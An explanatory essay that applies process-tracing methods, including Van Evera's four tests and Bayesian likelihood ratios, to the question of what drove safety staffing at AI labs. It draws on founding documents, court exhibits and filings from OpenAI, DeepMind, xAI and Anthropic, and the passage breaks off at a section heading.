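Process tracing tests rival explanations against detailed evidence from inside one case. It is the usual way to find out whether leaders, funders or staff shaped safety staffing at a particular AI lab, which studies of other industries cannot show. If a lab's safety team grew from 20 people to 100 in a year, the evidence might include budget papers, emails, job offers and interviews with the people who approved the hiring.

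The term "process tracing" comes from psychologists who studied the steps by which people reach decisions. The political scientist Alexander George brought it into the study of international politics in 1979, and he and Andrew Bennett did much to develop it. In 1997 Stephen Van Evera described four tests that researchers still use. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, explained the tests for students. In 2019 he added a note advising readers to combine them with newer work on probability and on how rival explanations relate.

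### How it differs from history and from comparison

A narrative history might describe how a lab's founder became worried about AI, raised money and then hired 50 safety researchers. That sequence is consistent with the founder's beliefs driving the hiring, but also with investors insisting on it. A process tracer has to list the rival explanations, work out what evidence to expect under each, and judge how well the actual evidence separates them. Good historians often do this too. Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, notes that researchers often run such tests without spelling them out. If they do spell them out, a reader who disagrees with the conclusion can point to the step that went wrong.

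Process tracers also break each explanation into a chain of smaller steps. Under belief-driven allocation, a worried leader might ask for a larger safety budget, the board might approve it, recruiters might advertise the jobs and researchers might accept them. Under funder selection, the chain might start with an investor who makes safety hiring a condition of the money. Wang (2026), in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case*, says the methodologists Derek Beach and Rasmus Brun Pedersen criticize studies that leave out these steps. Their example is Nina Tannenwald's research on why the United States has avoided using nuclear weapons. They think it described the influence of a moral taboo too briefly to show how the taboo constrained anyone. "The leader's worry created a safety culture" would have the same fault, because it gives a researcher very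 little to look for.

Cross-case comparison uses the same few facts about every case, such as each lab's safety share and whether its leader is worried. Collier calls these data-set observations. Process tracing uses causal-process observations, which are pieces of information about how an outcome came about. The researcher doesn't need the same kind for every lab. An email in which a chief executive refuses to cut the safety team is evidence about that lab even if no other lab has released its emails. The researcher also doesn't have to make the usual regression assumption that one formula links belief to staffing at every lab.

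### Many observations from one case

The psychologist Donald Campbell once thought single case studies were almost worthless, because one case can't show which of many possible causes produced an outcome. He changed his mind in a 1975 article. He argued that a good explanation of one fact about a case also implies many other things about it, and that a careful researcher will drop the explanation if most of them turn out to be false. A single case can therefore supply many observations, each a separate test of the explanation.

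Process tracing helps with the shortage of labs because it can test an explanation against several facts from the same lab. A comparison uses only one figure from each lab, the share of its staff who work on safety. But if leaders' beliefs set that share, they should also affect who proposed the safety team, who opposed it, what reasons they gave at the time and what happened when money ran short. If a false explanation had an even chance of matching each of five independent facts, it would match all five only about 3% of the time.

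But the extra observations are useful only if the rival explanations predict different things. A lab with a worried leader and worried investors will probably hold safety meetings and publish safety research whether the leader or the investors are responsible for the staffing. A hundred such facts would leave the design as indeterminate as before. The observations also need to be reasonably independent. If ten employees repeat the founding story they heard at their induction, their accounts count as at most one observation.

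An explanation can also be too flexible. Someone who thinks leaders' beliefs set safety staffing can credit the leader's worry if the safety team grows, and can say the leader now prefers other ways of reducing risk if it shrinks. Researchers can make this harder by deciding beforehand what would count against the explanation. Mahoney thinks evidence can still be strong if the researcher thought of the test only after finding the evidence, because detectives often stumble on a decisive clue they weren't looking for.

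Campbell's argument has led to some attempts at a formal procedure. *Building in Degrees of Freedom Analysis in Case Study Research* (2016) describes using one such procedure to compare how well four theories of group decision-making fitted organisations' behaviour, and says the technique is rarely used.

Even a successful study of one lab answers a narrower question than the comparison was meant to answer. It might show that Dario Amodei's worry helped to build Anthropic's safety team without showing that another leader's worry would do the same elsewhere. A memo might also prove that a leader's worry mattered without showing whether it added five researchers or 50. *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a guide from the development research institute IIED, says the method can show how and why a cause produced an effect but cannot estimate the net effect of an intervention.

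### The four tests

Van Evera's tests differ in how much a researcher learns from passing them and from failing them.

A **straw-in-the-wind test** provides weak evidence either way. Suppose a chief executive spoke about AI catastrophe at a staff meeting in the month that safety hiring began. This slightly supports the idea that the executive's beliefs influenced safety staffing, but a leader might give the same talk to please investors or employees. An executive who gave no such talk may still have been worried.

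A **hoop test** is one that an explanation must pass to stay plausible, though passing it proves little. If a leader's worry caused a burst of safety hiring, the leader must have been worried before the decision to hire. Clear evidence that the worry began a year after that decision would rule out this explanation of the burst. Evidence that it began earlier would leave the explanation plausible, but most heads of frontier labs have said they are worried, so the explanation would pass this test at many labs even if leaders' beliefs had no effect on hiring.

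Passing a **smoking-gun test** strongly supports an explanation, but failing one only slightly weakens the explanation. For example, researchers might find a private memo in which the chief executive overrules investors and managers to double the safety team, citing fear of catastrophe. This would be hard to explain if the leader's beliefs had no influence. But not finding such a memo would be only weak evidence against that influence, because a leader could double the team for the same reason without anyone opposing it or writing it down.

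A **doubly decisive test** confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. Suppose a researcher had complete and accurate minutes of the meeting that set the safety budget. If the minutes showed that the leader demanded an increase out of fear while the funders and staff resisted, belief-driven allocation would be the right explanation of that decision and its rivals would be wrong. If they showed that the leader opposed the increase, belief-driven allocation would be wrong. Single tests this strong are rare in social science, as Collier notes, although several weaker tests combined can sometimes achieve the same result.

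Researchers may treat the same evidence as different tests. Collier's running example is "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which someone appears to have killed a racehorse trainer with a savage blow. One suspect is timid. If timid people never commit savage murders, he fails a hoop test and is innocent, but if they only rarely do, his timidity is a straw in the wind. Similarly, a leader's private email about AI catastrophe might look like a smoking gun to a researcher who thinks private emails are honest, but much weaker to one who noticed that the leader was trying to recruit the recipient.

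Mahoney adds that hoop tests vary in difficulty, and that passing a hard one does support an explanation. His example is Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen's study of Kerala, an Indian state where women were thought to have relatively high status. If women did have high status there, female literacy and survival rates should have been high. Those conditions were unusual in India, so finding them in Kerala was good evidence of women's status. For an AI lab, a hard hoop test would look for something that must be present if leaders' beliefs set safety staffing, but is uncommon otherwise. A leader's general statement of concern is too common to qualify.

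Failing a smoking-gun test can also weaken an explanation. If a lab had released every email its chief executive ever sent, a researcher would expect to find some trace of an argument about safety hiring, and finding none would be strong evidence against the idea that leaders' beliefs set safety staffing. The same absence would be very weak evidence at a lab that releases almost nothing.

### Putting numbers on the tests

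Probability theory can express all four tests with a single rule. The probability of an explanation before the researcher sees a piece of evidence is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the explanation is true, divided by how probable it is if a rival is true. A ratio of 1 means the evidence supports neither explanation over the other.

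Suppose a researcher considers only belief-driven allocation, funder selection and staff selection, assumes that exactly one is true, and gives each a prior of one third. The odds on belief-driven allocation are then 1 to 2. Suppose also that the researcher would find the chief executive's memo with probability 0.20 if belief-driven allocation is true and 0.02 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.02 = 10, so finding the memo raises the odds to 10 to 2, a probability of 10/12, or about 83%.

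If the researcher searches and finds no memo, the calculation uses the probabilities of not finding one, 0.80 and 0.98. The likelihood ratio is about 0.82, so the probability of belief-driven allocation falls only from 33% to 29%. Finding no memo is also much more likely than finding one, which the researcher should expect, before searching, only about 8% of the time.

The hoop test checks whether the leader was worried before the hiring decision. Suppose the probability of finding that they were is 0.95 if belief-driven allocation is true and 0.60 if it is false. Passing gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 and raises the probability that the explanation is true to 44%. Failing gives a ratio of 0.05 ÷ 0.40, or one eighth, and cuts it to 6%. It doesn't fall to zero because the researcher allowed a one-in-twenty chance of missing evidence of an earlier worry even if the explanation is true.

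The table adds invented probabilities for the other two tests. The prior is one third throughout.

| Test | Probability of passing if the explanation is true | Probability of passing if it is false | Posterior after passing | Posterior after failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 43% | 25% |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.60 | 44% | 6% |
| Smoking gun | 0.20 | 0.02 | 83% | 29% |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.02 | 96% | 2% |

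Passing this hoop test raises the probability hardly more than passing the straw-in-the-wind test. But if only 10% of leaders would pass the hoop test when the explanation was false, passing it would raise the probability to 83%, as much as finding the memo did. This illustrates Mahoney's point about hard hoop tests. The same arithmetic illustrates his point about smoking guns. If the lab's records were so complete that the researcher had an 80% chance of finding the memo when the explanation was true, not finding it would reduce the probability to 9%.

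The results depend heavily on how likely the evidence would be if the explanation were false. If leaders write such memos for other reasons more often than the researcher assumed, and the true probability is 0.10 rather than 0.02, the memo raises the probability of belief-driven allocation to 50% instead of 83%. Nobody has a data set of private memos by the heads of AI labs to estimate that figure from.

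### Generalisations from outside the case

Mahoney's account of the tests explains why that figure is needed. Evidence from a case supports a conclusion only when combined with a generalisation the researcher already accepts. In Theda Skocpol's work on revolutions, for example, peasants need some land and some freedom from supervision to form strong communities. Given that generalisation, the claim that peasants in eastern Prussia had such communities fails a hoop test, because they had little land and landlords supervised their work closely.

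Some of the generalisations used in process tracing come from comparing cases. The sociologist Barrington Moore argued that the enclosure of common land was necessary for democracy in England because it destroyed traditional peasant society. His argument relied on the claim that democracy could not develop alongside a powerful traditional peasantry, which he based on countries such as Germany, Japan, Russia and China. Process tracing can therefore bring back the problem it was meant to solve, that there are too few cases to compare. If testing whether leaders' beliefs determine safety staffing at Anthropic requires a generalisation about how worried leaders of AI labs behave, there are only about five labs to base it on.

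But many tests need only a generalisation about a small step. Some are close to truisms, such as that a leader cannot act on a worry they don't yet have, or that a company cannot pay salaries with money it cannot get. Mahoney defends using such claims because a researcher can be very confident in them. He also thinks they are easier to find when two steps are close together in time. A researcher can more easily tell whether an investor's threat caused a budget change the next day than whether a founder's worry caused a large safety team six years later.

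Other generalisations can come from a much larger group than frontier labs. To interpret the lack of a safety condition in an investment contract, a researcher needs to know how often investors who demand something put it in writing. Lawyers who have worked on thousands of start-ups could give a useful answer, based on far more than five cases. It would still be approximate, because investors who want safety research may behave differently from those who want a seat on the board.

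The hardest generalisations to obtain are about things peculiar to these labs, such as how often their leaders exaggerate a fear of catastrophe in private. Researchers with many cases might estimate some of what they need statistically. *The integration of Bayesian regression analysis and Bayesian process tracing* (Behrens and Rohlfing, 2025) combines regression with process tracing for research of that kind. With only five labs, regression would add little. A researcher would have to rely on judgement for these generalisations, and the tests that use them would usually be weak "straw-in-the-wind" tests, even if the researcher gave them a stronger label.

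### Showing that one step caused the next

A researcher could find every step in the chain (the leader was worried, asked for money, got it and hired safety researchers) and still not know whether each step caused the next. Rosa Runhardt, a philosopher of social science, has argued that process tracers often fail to show such causal links. One of her examples is Kristin Bakke's study of the Second Chechen War, which found that foreign fighters arrived, schools and training camps followed, and insurgents then adopted more radical tactics such as suicide bombing. Runhardt objected that Bakke had not shown what would have happened if the foreign fighters had stayed away.

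Runhardt's remedy is to look for similar conflicts without foreign fighters. For AI, this would require a lab much like Anthropic but with an unworried leader, and there isn't one. Wang objects more generally that most cases social scientists study are too unusual to have a close match.

Mahoney replaces one large counterfactual with smaller ones. If a leader's approval was necessary for the safety budget, and the leader would not have approved it without being worried, then the worry was necessary for the budget. The researcher still has to judge something that didn't happen, but it is easier to judge whether a particular person would have signed a particular budget than what the whole company would have looked like under a different leader. Even the smaller judgement is not easy if investors were urging the leader to sign.

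Wang proposes looking closely at the details of an outcome, because different causes tend to leave different marks on it. Bennett did this with the Soviet Union's decision not to use force to save its allies in 1989. Bennett argued that the lessons Soviet leaders had learned from their failed war in Afghanistan explained the timing of the policy change better than economic decline or domestic politics did.

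Researchers can examine many details of a safety team, such as its research topics, its members and when it began to grow. If an investor who fears engineered viruses drove the hiring, the new staff should include people who work on biological weapons. If existing employees drove it, many of the recruits may be their former colleagues. Wang presents this as a partial solution because these expectations depend on further assumptions, such as that the investor's interests differ from the leader's. If a lab's founders, funders and staff come from the same circles, they may fear the same things and know the same people, in which case the details will fit every explanation about equally well.

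### The dispute over formal weights

Many process tracers accept that their reasoning resembles Bayes' rule but disagree about whether to put numbers in it. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, argue that researchers should. They treat a probability as a reasonable degree of belief given limited information, so it applies to one-off events as well as repeatable ones such as coin tosses. To show how their method worked, they returned to Fairfield's earlier study of taxes on economic elites, which had used the four tests, and replaced the tests with explicit likelihood ratios.

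Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, called Fairfield and Charman's later book the first comprehensive approach of its kind. In it, they measure evidence in decibels, defined as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 10 is 10 decibels and a ratio of 1,000 is 30. Adding decibels is easier than multiplying ratios, and people are used to thinking of loudness in this way. Fairfield and Charman gave 30 decibels to their example of a smoking gun, another clue from "Silver Blaze". The invented memo about safety hiring is worth only 10. At 30 decibels, it would have raised the probability of belief-driven allocation from 33% to 99.8%.

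Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs prefer to derive the likelihoods from a causal model, a diagram of what affects what together with probabilities for each link. Their book's chapter *Bayesian Answers* explains the updating involved. For example, suppose that a leader's worry can affect the safety team only by prompting the leader to ask for a bigger safety budget, and that a researcher makes the following assumptions:

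- At 50% of labs the leader would ask only if worried, at 10% the leader would ask anyway, and at 40% the leader would never ask.
- Independently of this, 40% of labs would build a large safety team only if the leader asked, 20% would build one anyway, and 40% would never build one.

If a lab has both a worried leader and a large team, there is a 45% chance that the worry caused the team. A lab with a worried leader has a 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 probability of getting a large team because of the worry, and a 0.44 probability of having one for any reason. The 0.44 combines 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 from cases where the leader asked for the budget and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 from cases where the leader didn't. Dividing 0.20 by 0.44 gives the 45%. This chance rises to 0.20/0.36, or 56%, if the researcher finds that the leader asked for the budget, and falls to zero if the leader never asked.

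The budget request is therefore a hoop test, and the researcher did not have to decide that in advance. To build the model, the researcher also has to state assumptions that might otherwise go unnoticed, such as that worry affects staffing only through the budget. But the researcher still has to supply the percentages, and for frontier labs most of them would be guesses.

Supporters of Bayesian process tracing, which gives evidence formal weights, had claimed that it helps researchers take rival explanations seriously and protects them from confirmation bias. Zaks (2020), in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, concluded that the method, as it stood, introduced more bias than it corrected. A researcher who already favours an explanation can give the supporting evidence generous weights, probably without meaning to, and the calculation then makes the explanation look better supported than it is. Bennett,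 Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, replied in defence of the method and tried to clear up what they saw as misunderstandings about evidence and rival hypotheses.

*A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper, 2026) gives an example of how much the weights can matter. A researcher has twelve pieces of evidence about why a democracy collapsed. Nine favour the researcher's explanation, including one smoking gun, and three favour a rival. The researcher gives ordinary evidence a likelihood ratio of 5 and the smoking gun 50, and concludes that the evidence as a whole is 156,250 times as probable under the favoured explanation as under the rival. A colleague agrees about which explanation each piece favours but uses ratios of 1.5 and 2 respectively, and gets a total of about 15.

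López and colleagues propose using the count of nine to three, which the two people agree on. They assume that more than half of all the evidence that could be found would favour the researcher's explanation if it is right, and at most half would if the rival is right. Averaging over the possible proportions on each side gives a ratio of about 21. Setting the rival's proportion at exactly half, the value most favourable to it, lowers the ratio to 2.7. Their rule is to set the rival aside only if the higher ratio is at least 20 and the lower one is above 1, so nine to three just passes.

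They also calculate how much bias in the search for evidence would reverse the result. If the researcher was 1% more likely to find a favourable piece of evidence than an unfavourable one, nine favourable pieces to three unfavourable would no longer pass. If the smoking gun counts as ten ordinary pieces, the result still passes when the researcher was up to 2.33 times as likely to find favourable evidence as unfavourable.

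Search bias is almost certainly far above 1% for frontier labs. Their leaders publish essays and give interviews about their beliefs, while investors' demands mostly stay in private contracts and conversations. A researcher could easily find nine pieces of evidence for belief-driven allocation and three for funder selection even if funders had made every important decision. For the same reason, the assumption that most of the evidence supports the true explanation is doubtful here. The calculation is still useful because it gives readers a specific figure to debate instead of a vague worry about bias.

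Numbers seem worth using to show how a conclusion would change under someone else's assumptions. If reasonable probabilities for the chief executive's memo give anything from 50% to 83%, reporting the range is more honest than reporting either figure alone. A researcher who only calls the memo a "smoking gun" has made the same kind of judgement but has given readers less chance to check it.

### Explanations that can all be true

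The calculations with a prior of one third assumed that exactly one of the three explanations was true, which is unlikely for safety staffing. A worried leader might propose a safety team, a worried investor might pay for it, and worried employees might recruit their friends to it. In *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)* (2017), Zaks argued that explanations in social science are very rarely mutually exclusive, although most advice on process tracing had assumed they were. Evidence for one explanation may not weaken another, and sometimes it supports both.

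Bennett and colleagues answer that a researcher can apply Bayes' rule even when several causes act together, as long as the hypotheses exclude one another, as "only the leader mattered", "only the funders mattered" and "both mattered" do. With three possible causes and at least one of them at work, there are seven such hypotheses. If all seven are equally probable, each cause has a prior probability of four sevenths, or 57%, because it appears in four of them.

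Suppose the researcher now finds the chief executive's memo, and the probability of finding it is 0.20 whenever the leader's beliefs contributed and 0.02 otherwise. The table compares the results with those from the earlier assumption that only one explanation is true.

| Cause | Exactly one cause: before | Exactly one cause: after | One or more causes: before | One or more causes: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
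| Leader's beliefs | 33% | 83% | 57% | 93% |
| Funders | 33% | 8% | 57% | 51% |
| Staff | 33% | 8% | 57% | 51% |

The memo nearly rules out the funders as a cause if only one cause can be at work, but it barely lowers their probability if several can. In this calculation, the memo contains no evidence about the funders. Their probability falls from 57% to 51% only because the researcher assumed that something must have caused the staffing, and the memo shows that the leader's beliefs were probably at least part of the cause.

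The seven hypotheses are still a simplification. "The leader and the funders both mattered" covers both a lab where the leader did nearly everything and one where the leader merely agreed to the funders' plan. Splitting each combination by how much each factor contributed would produce dozens of hypotheses, with no obvious place to stop, and the researcher would need a separate likelihood for each.

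A more manageable approach is to test separately whether the leader's beliefs, the funders and the staff each contributed. A letter in which an investor offers money because the founder fears catastrophe and plans a large safety team would be evidence that both the founder's beliefs and the investor's choice contributed. To find out whether the investor's choice made any difference, the researcher would need further evidence, such as whether other investors had offered the same money without caring about safety.

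## Evidence from founding documents

Founders usually write a lab's first documents before it has a safety team, so the team's size cannot have influenced the text. This makes founding documents useful for tracing whether the founders' beliefs led to the team. They include incorporation papers, investment contracts, launch announcements and private letters. Their main weakness is that founders write most of them to persuade somebody, such as an investor or a recruit.

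### What each explanation predicts

The founders of an AI lab are likely to write that AI should benefit humanity, whatever later determines the lab's safety staffing. Telling the explanations apart requires more specific findings, so the table gives a hoop test and a smoking gun for each. Commercial motive here means hiring safety staff because customers want them.

| Explanation | Hoop test | Smoking gun |
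|---|---|---|
| Belief-driven allocation | The leader expressed worry before planning the lab | A private paper in which the leader insists on safety staff against the wishes of funders or colleagues |
| Funder selection | At least one early funder cared about AI risk before investing | A contract in which the investor's own first draft makes safety research a condition of the money |
| Staff selection | Early recruits cared about AI risk before they joined | A letter in which recruits refuse to join without a safety team, followed by a change of plan |
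| Commercial motive | The founders expected customers to care about safety | A business plan that sets the size of the safety team by what customers will pay for |

Anthropic passes the hoop tests for leaders, funders and staff, because people in all three groups were worried about AI before the company existed. A common cause, such as founders who come from AI safety circles, would leave much the same documents as staffing decisions driven by beliefs. Even smoking-gun evidence would show only what the founders planned, and they could plan a large safety team without ever building it.

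### OpenAI's public texts

Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research company. OpenAI (2015) wrote that human-level AI could do enormous good or enormous damage, and that the world would need a leading lab able to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. The statement expresses mild worry and does not mention a safety team.

The announcement was also a recruiting advertisement. Brockman and Sutskever hoped that the lab's goal and structure would be "what matters most to the best in the field", and they promised to encourage researchers to publish. They also listed nine donors, including Brockman and the two co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Because some leaders were also donors, belief-driven allocation and funder selection are hard to separate even in principle. If Musk gave money because he feared AI, he was both acting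 on his beliefs as a leader and choosing which lab to support as a funder.

OpenAI has since changed the text of its 2015 announcement. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the original the day it was published, including the hope that AI will be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words from OpenAI's website a day later. The version now on the website ends the phrase at "as possible" but still carries the 2015 date. "Safely" was the only word in the announcement related to "safe", so a researcher who searched the current page for such words would find none and might conclude that the founders had not mentioned safety.

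OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, is much more explicit. OpenAI committed to doing the research needed to make AGI safe. It also promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. A commitment to research is a more direct reason to hire safety staff than a general wish to benefit humanity. But OpenAI already employed safety researchers by then, including Dario Amodei, and it drew on feedback from people inside and outside the company when writing the charter, so the staff may have shaped the charter rather than the other way round. OpenAI also wrote in the charter that it expected to need substantial resources, and within a year it had set up a for-profit arm to raise them.

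### Emails and a diary from Musk v. Altman

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of abandoning the founding mission and profiting from it. The case went to trial in spring 2026. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reported that the jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late. The judge accepted this advisory verdict and dismissed the case. The jury therefore never reached the questions at the centre of Musk's case (Michigan Public, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), one of them was whether the founders' messages to him had created a charitable trust, which would have bound them to the purpose for which he gave money.

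So the outcome does not show who was right about the founding papers. But the trial record, with more than 20 witnesses and hundreds of exhibits, gives researchers a much better view of OpenAI's founding than of any other lab's.

One exhibit, which The Verge (2026) marked as among the most important, is a June 2015 email in which Altman sent Musk a five-part plan for an AI lab. Altman wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and that Musk's public support would help with recruiting. Altman wanted Musk's backing, and Musk was already well known for fearing AI, so even a founder with no such worries would have had good reason to write the same sentence about safety. The email therefore gives only limited support to the claim that Altman's worry shaped the lab from the start, even though it is private and six months older than OpenAI.

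A blog post that Altman published in February 2015, some months before he sent Musk the plan, is better evidence. In it he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. The hypothesis of belief-driven allocation therefore passes its hoop test at OpenAI.

Other emails show the founders choosing public words for their effect. In November 2015 Musk urged the others to announce $1 billion in funding rather than $100 million, to avoid sounding hopeless beside Google and Facebook. In January 2016, three weeks after the announcement promised to share research freely, Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for now, partly "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI published both emails in 2024 to answer Musk's accusations. The emails are about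 money and openness, but the same people wrote the public statements about safety, which deserve some of the same suspicion.

The strongest private evidence for belief comes from September 2017, when the founders were negotiating with Musk over who would control a planned for-profit version of OpenAI. Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that the lab's purpose included avoiding a dictatorship based on AGI, and that they could not accept a structure that might let him become the dictator. Musk, OpenAI's main donor, replied the same day that he would stop funding the lab until they committed to staying with the nonprofit. Their appeal to risk is hard to explain as fundraising because it endangered that funding.

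Brockman was also keeping a diary. The Ringer (2026) quotes an entry in which he wondered when he would "be free and truly own my destiny". In another, from 2017, he asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. He may have sincerely feared an AGI dictatorship and also wanted to be rich and independent of Musk. Either motive would explain why he resisted Musk. Neither the letter nor the diary entries concern the size of a safety team.

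### DeepMind's terms with Google

Google has never published the contract under which it bought DeepMind in 2014. The Information, a technology news site, reported at the time that DeepMind's founders had pushed Google to set up an ethics board. The founders later said the deal also ruled out military uses of their technology. In 2019 The Economist's magazine *1843* described an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" that would put any AGI DeepMind built under the control of such a board.

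People selling a company usually want a high price and few complications. Demands like these could have lowered Google's offer or ended the talks, so they are better evidence of conviction than a launch announcement. They also make it unlikely that Google, as the new funder, imposed an interest in safety on DeepMind. But Jaan Tallinn, an early investor worried about AI safety, may have encouraged the founders to ask for a board.

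The founders may instead have wanted to keep control of their own work. A board that could overrule Google on AGI would protect their independence as well as the public, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind later spent years seeking more autonomy from Google without success. An ethics board also needs only a few members and no safety researchers. The terms are therefore fairly good evidence that the founders cared who controlled AGI, but weak evidence about why Google DeepMind has the safety staff it has.

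### xAI's launch statements

Musk announced xAI in July 2023 with the goal of understanding "the true nature of the universe". The company named Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser, but it did not announce a safety team. In a live audio discussion that week, Musk argued that a maximally curious AI would be the safest, because it would find humanity too interesting to destroy.

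Musk's July 2023 statement is more informative than his general warnings because it includes a view about what makes AI safe. If curiosity makes AI safe, a separate safety team has little to add. Someone who believed this statement would have predicted about as few safety staff as xAI had in 2025, when two or three people worked on preventing major harms. On this reading, xAI is not an exception to the claim that leaders' beliefs set safety staffing.

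The launch statements also fit a less flattering reading, that Musk wanted to build AI quickly and adopted a theory that justified doing so. In March 2023, the month he incorporated xAI, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models.

xAI's legal papers also show how little a mission clause can mean. The company began as a benefit corporation under Nevada law, which let its directors weigh its effects on society against profit. It had dropped that status by May 2024, CNBC reported. A researcher who looked only at the founding papers would have put xAI in the same group as Anthropic.

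### Anthropic's founding papers

If a hoop test required a lab founded out of fear of AI to mention safety in its legal purpose, Anthropic would fail. Willison (2026) looked at incorporation papers that Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the state of Delaware. In the earliest, from 2021, Anthropic's purpose is to develop AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit instead. None of this wording includes "safety" or "catastrophe".

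Yet several former employees told Nolan that the founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take AI safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflict between Altman and Amodei contributed. Lawyers tend to write corporate purposes broadly, so a word missing from one is very weak evidence about what the founders feared.

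The departure fits two explanations at once, because it is an example of staff selection at OpenAI, while the worry behind it counts as the leaders' belief at Anthropic.

The most useful part of Anthropic's founding documents concerns who controls the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published in 2023, describes five outside trustees with no financial stake in the company who would eventually elect most of its directors. According to a footnote, Anthropic wrote an earlier version of the trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the investment documents for its Series A, its first large funding round, in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023.

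The early date counts against a purely commercial explanation, because Anthropic had no product in 2021 and so no customers to impress. At most, the founders could have been anticipating what future customers would want. Investors also made a real concession in accepting the committee, since they normally expect directors to answer to shareholders.

How to interpret the clause depends on who proposed it. If the founders wrote it and pressed it on reluctant investors, it is strong evidence that the founders' beliefs shaped the company. If Tallinn, who led the Series A round, asked for it, it is close to a smoking gun for the influence of funders, at least over governance. The signed clause would read the same either way, so a researcher would need the earlier drafts or the emails that went with them.

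The investors also kept some protection. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and trustees then choose their successors, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Anthropic says that a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. An investor who cared only about money might have accepted those terms.

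Conditions set by investors would mostly appear in documents that outsiders cannot read. In October 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) listed the trust agreement, the voting agreement and the investors' rights agreement as unpublished. Earlier versions of the certificate of incorporation required special approval for certain decisions, which were listed in a secret agreement. The lack of a known contract making safety hiring a condition of investment is therefore very weak evidence against funder selection.

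### A close reading of the S-1

The S-1 that Anthropic filed in October 2026 is the company's most detailed public account of its governance, though it is not a founding document. It shows how one text can fit several explanations.

The cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) tie the company's legal form to its commitment to AI safety. This is what one would expect if the founders' beliefs drove its safety work, but a company that had adopted the same legal form to please its first investors, or because its employees demanded it, would describe it in the same way. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it could hardly leave out its public benefit, whatever its reasons for choosing that form.

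The filing also presents the company's focus on safety as something that may attract business customers. Amodei made the same point to Fortune, saying that Anthropic soon found "synergies" between its safety work and what companies want, because "businesses value trust and reliability". In his account, the founders started with safety and discovered the commercial benefit afterwards. If so, demand from customers might explain why the safety team kept growing but not why it began. But this account is convenient for Amodei, and he gave it after the commercial benefit had appeared.

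Anthropic's safety reputation also attracts staff. The State of AI notes that Jacob Coxon, the engineer who later quit over safety, had joined because of it. Any text that strengthens this reputation can therefore serve the founders' beliefs, sales and recruitment at once.

Suppose a lab like Anthropic would have a 98% chance of tying safety to its mission in an S-1 if its leaders' beliefs had driven its safety staffing, and a 95% chance if its funders or staff had driven it instead. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.03. Finding such a passage would therefore raise the probability that leaders' beliefs drove staffing from a prior of 33% to 34%.

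The sentence about customers is no stronger as evidence. Suppose leaders' beliefs, funders, staff and commercial motive each start with a 25% probability of being the explanation, and that such a sentence has a 90% chance of appearing if the motive was commercial and a 70% chance otherwise. Reading it raises the probability of commercial motive to 30% and lowers each of the others to about 23%.

The filing contains many similar passages, but they may not be independent evidence, because the same executives and lawyers prepared them for the same investors. Five independent passages with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would have a combined ratio of 7.6 and raise the probability of belief-driven allocation from 33% to 79%. If the five passages repeat one message, the combined ratio is still 1.5 and the probability rises only to 43%.

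Readers also disagree about the tone of the S-1. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called its warnings to investors the wildest in the history of such filings. The warnings run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing and 50,400 in that of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible and was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Both descriptions are fair, because the warnings are extreme for a share offering but mild to people who expect AI to kill everyone. A researcher who scored the S-1 for "concern about catastrophe" could therefore justify a high score or a low one.

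*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that Anthropic's models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research". If that continues, a worried leader could expand safety work by buying computing power instead of hiring people, which would make safety staffing a worse measure of the effect of that worry.

The other passage gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, through a single special share. The trust separately elects a majority of the board. New shareholders therefore have little formal power to make Anthropic cut its safety team. But this does not show who had power in 2021, when the company was small and needed money, because founders can often demand better terms once many investors want to buy.

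### Judging a document's audience and survival

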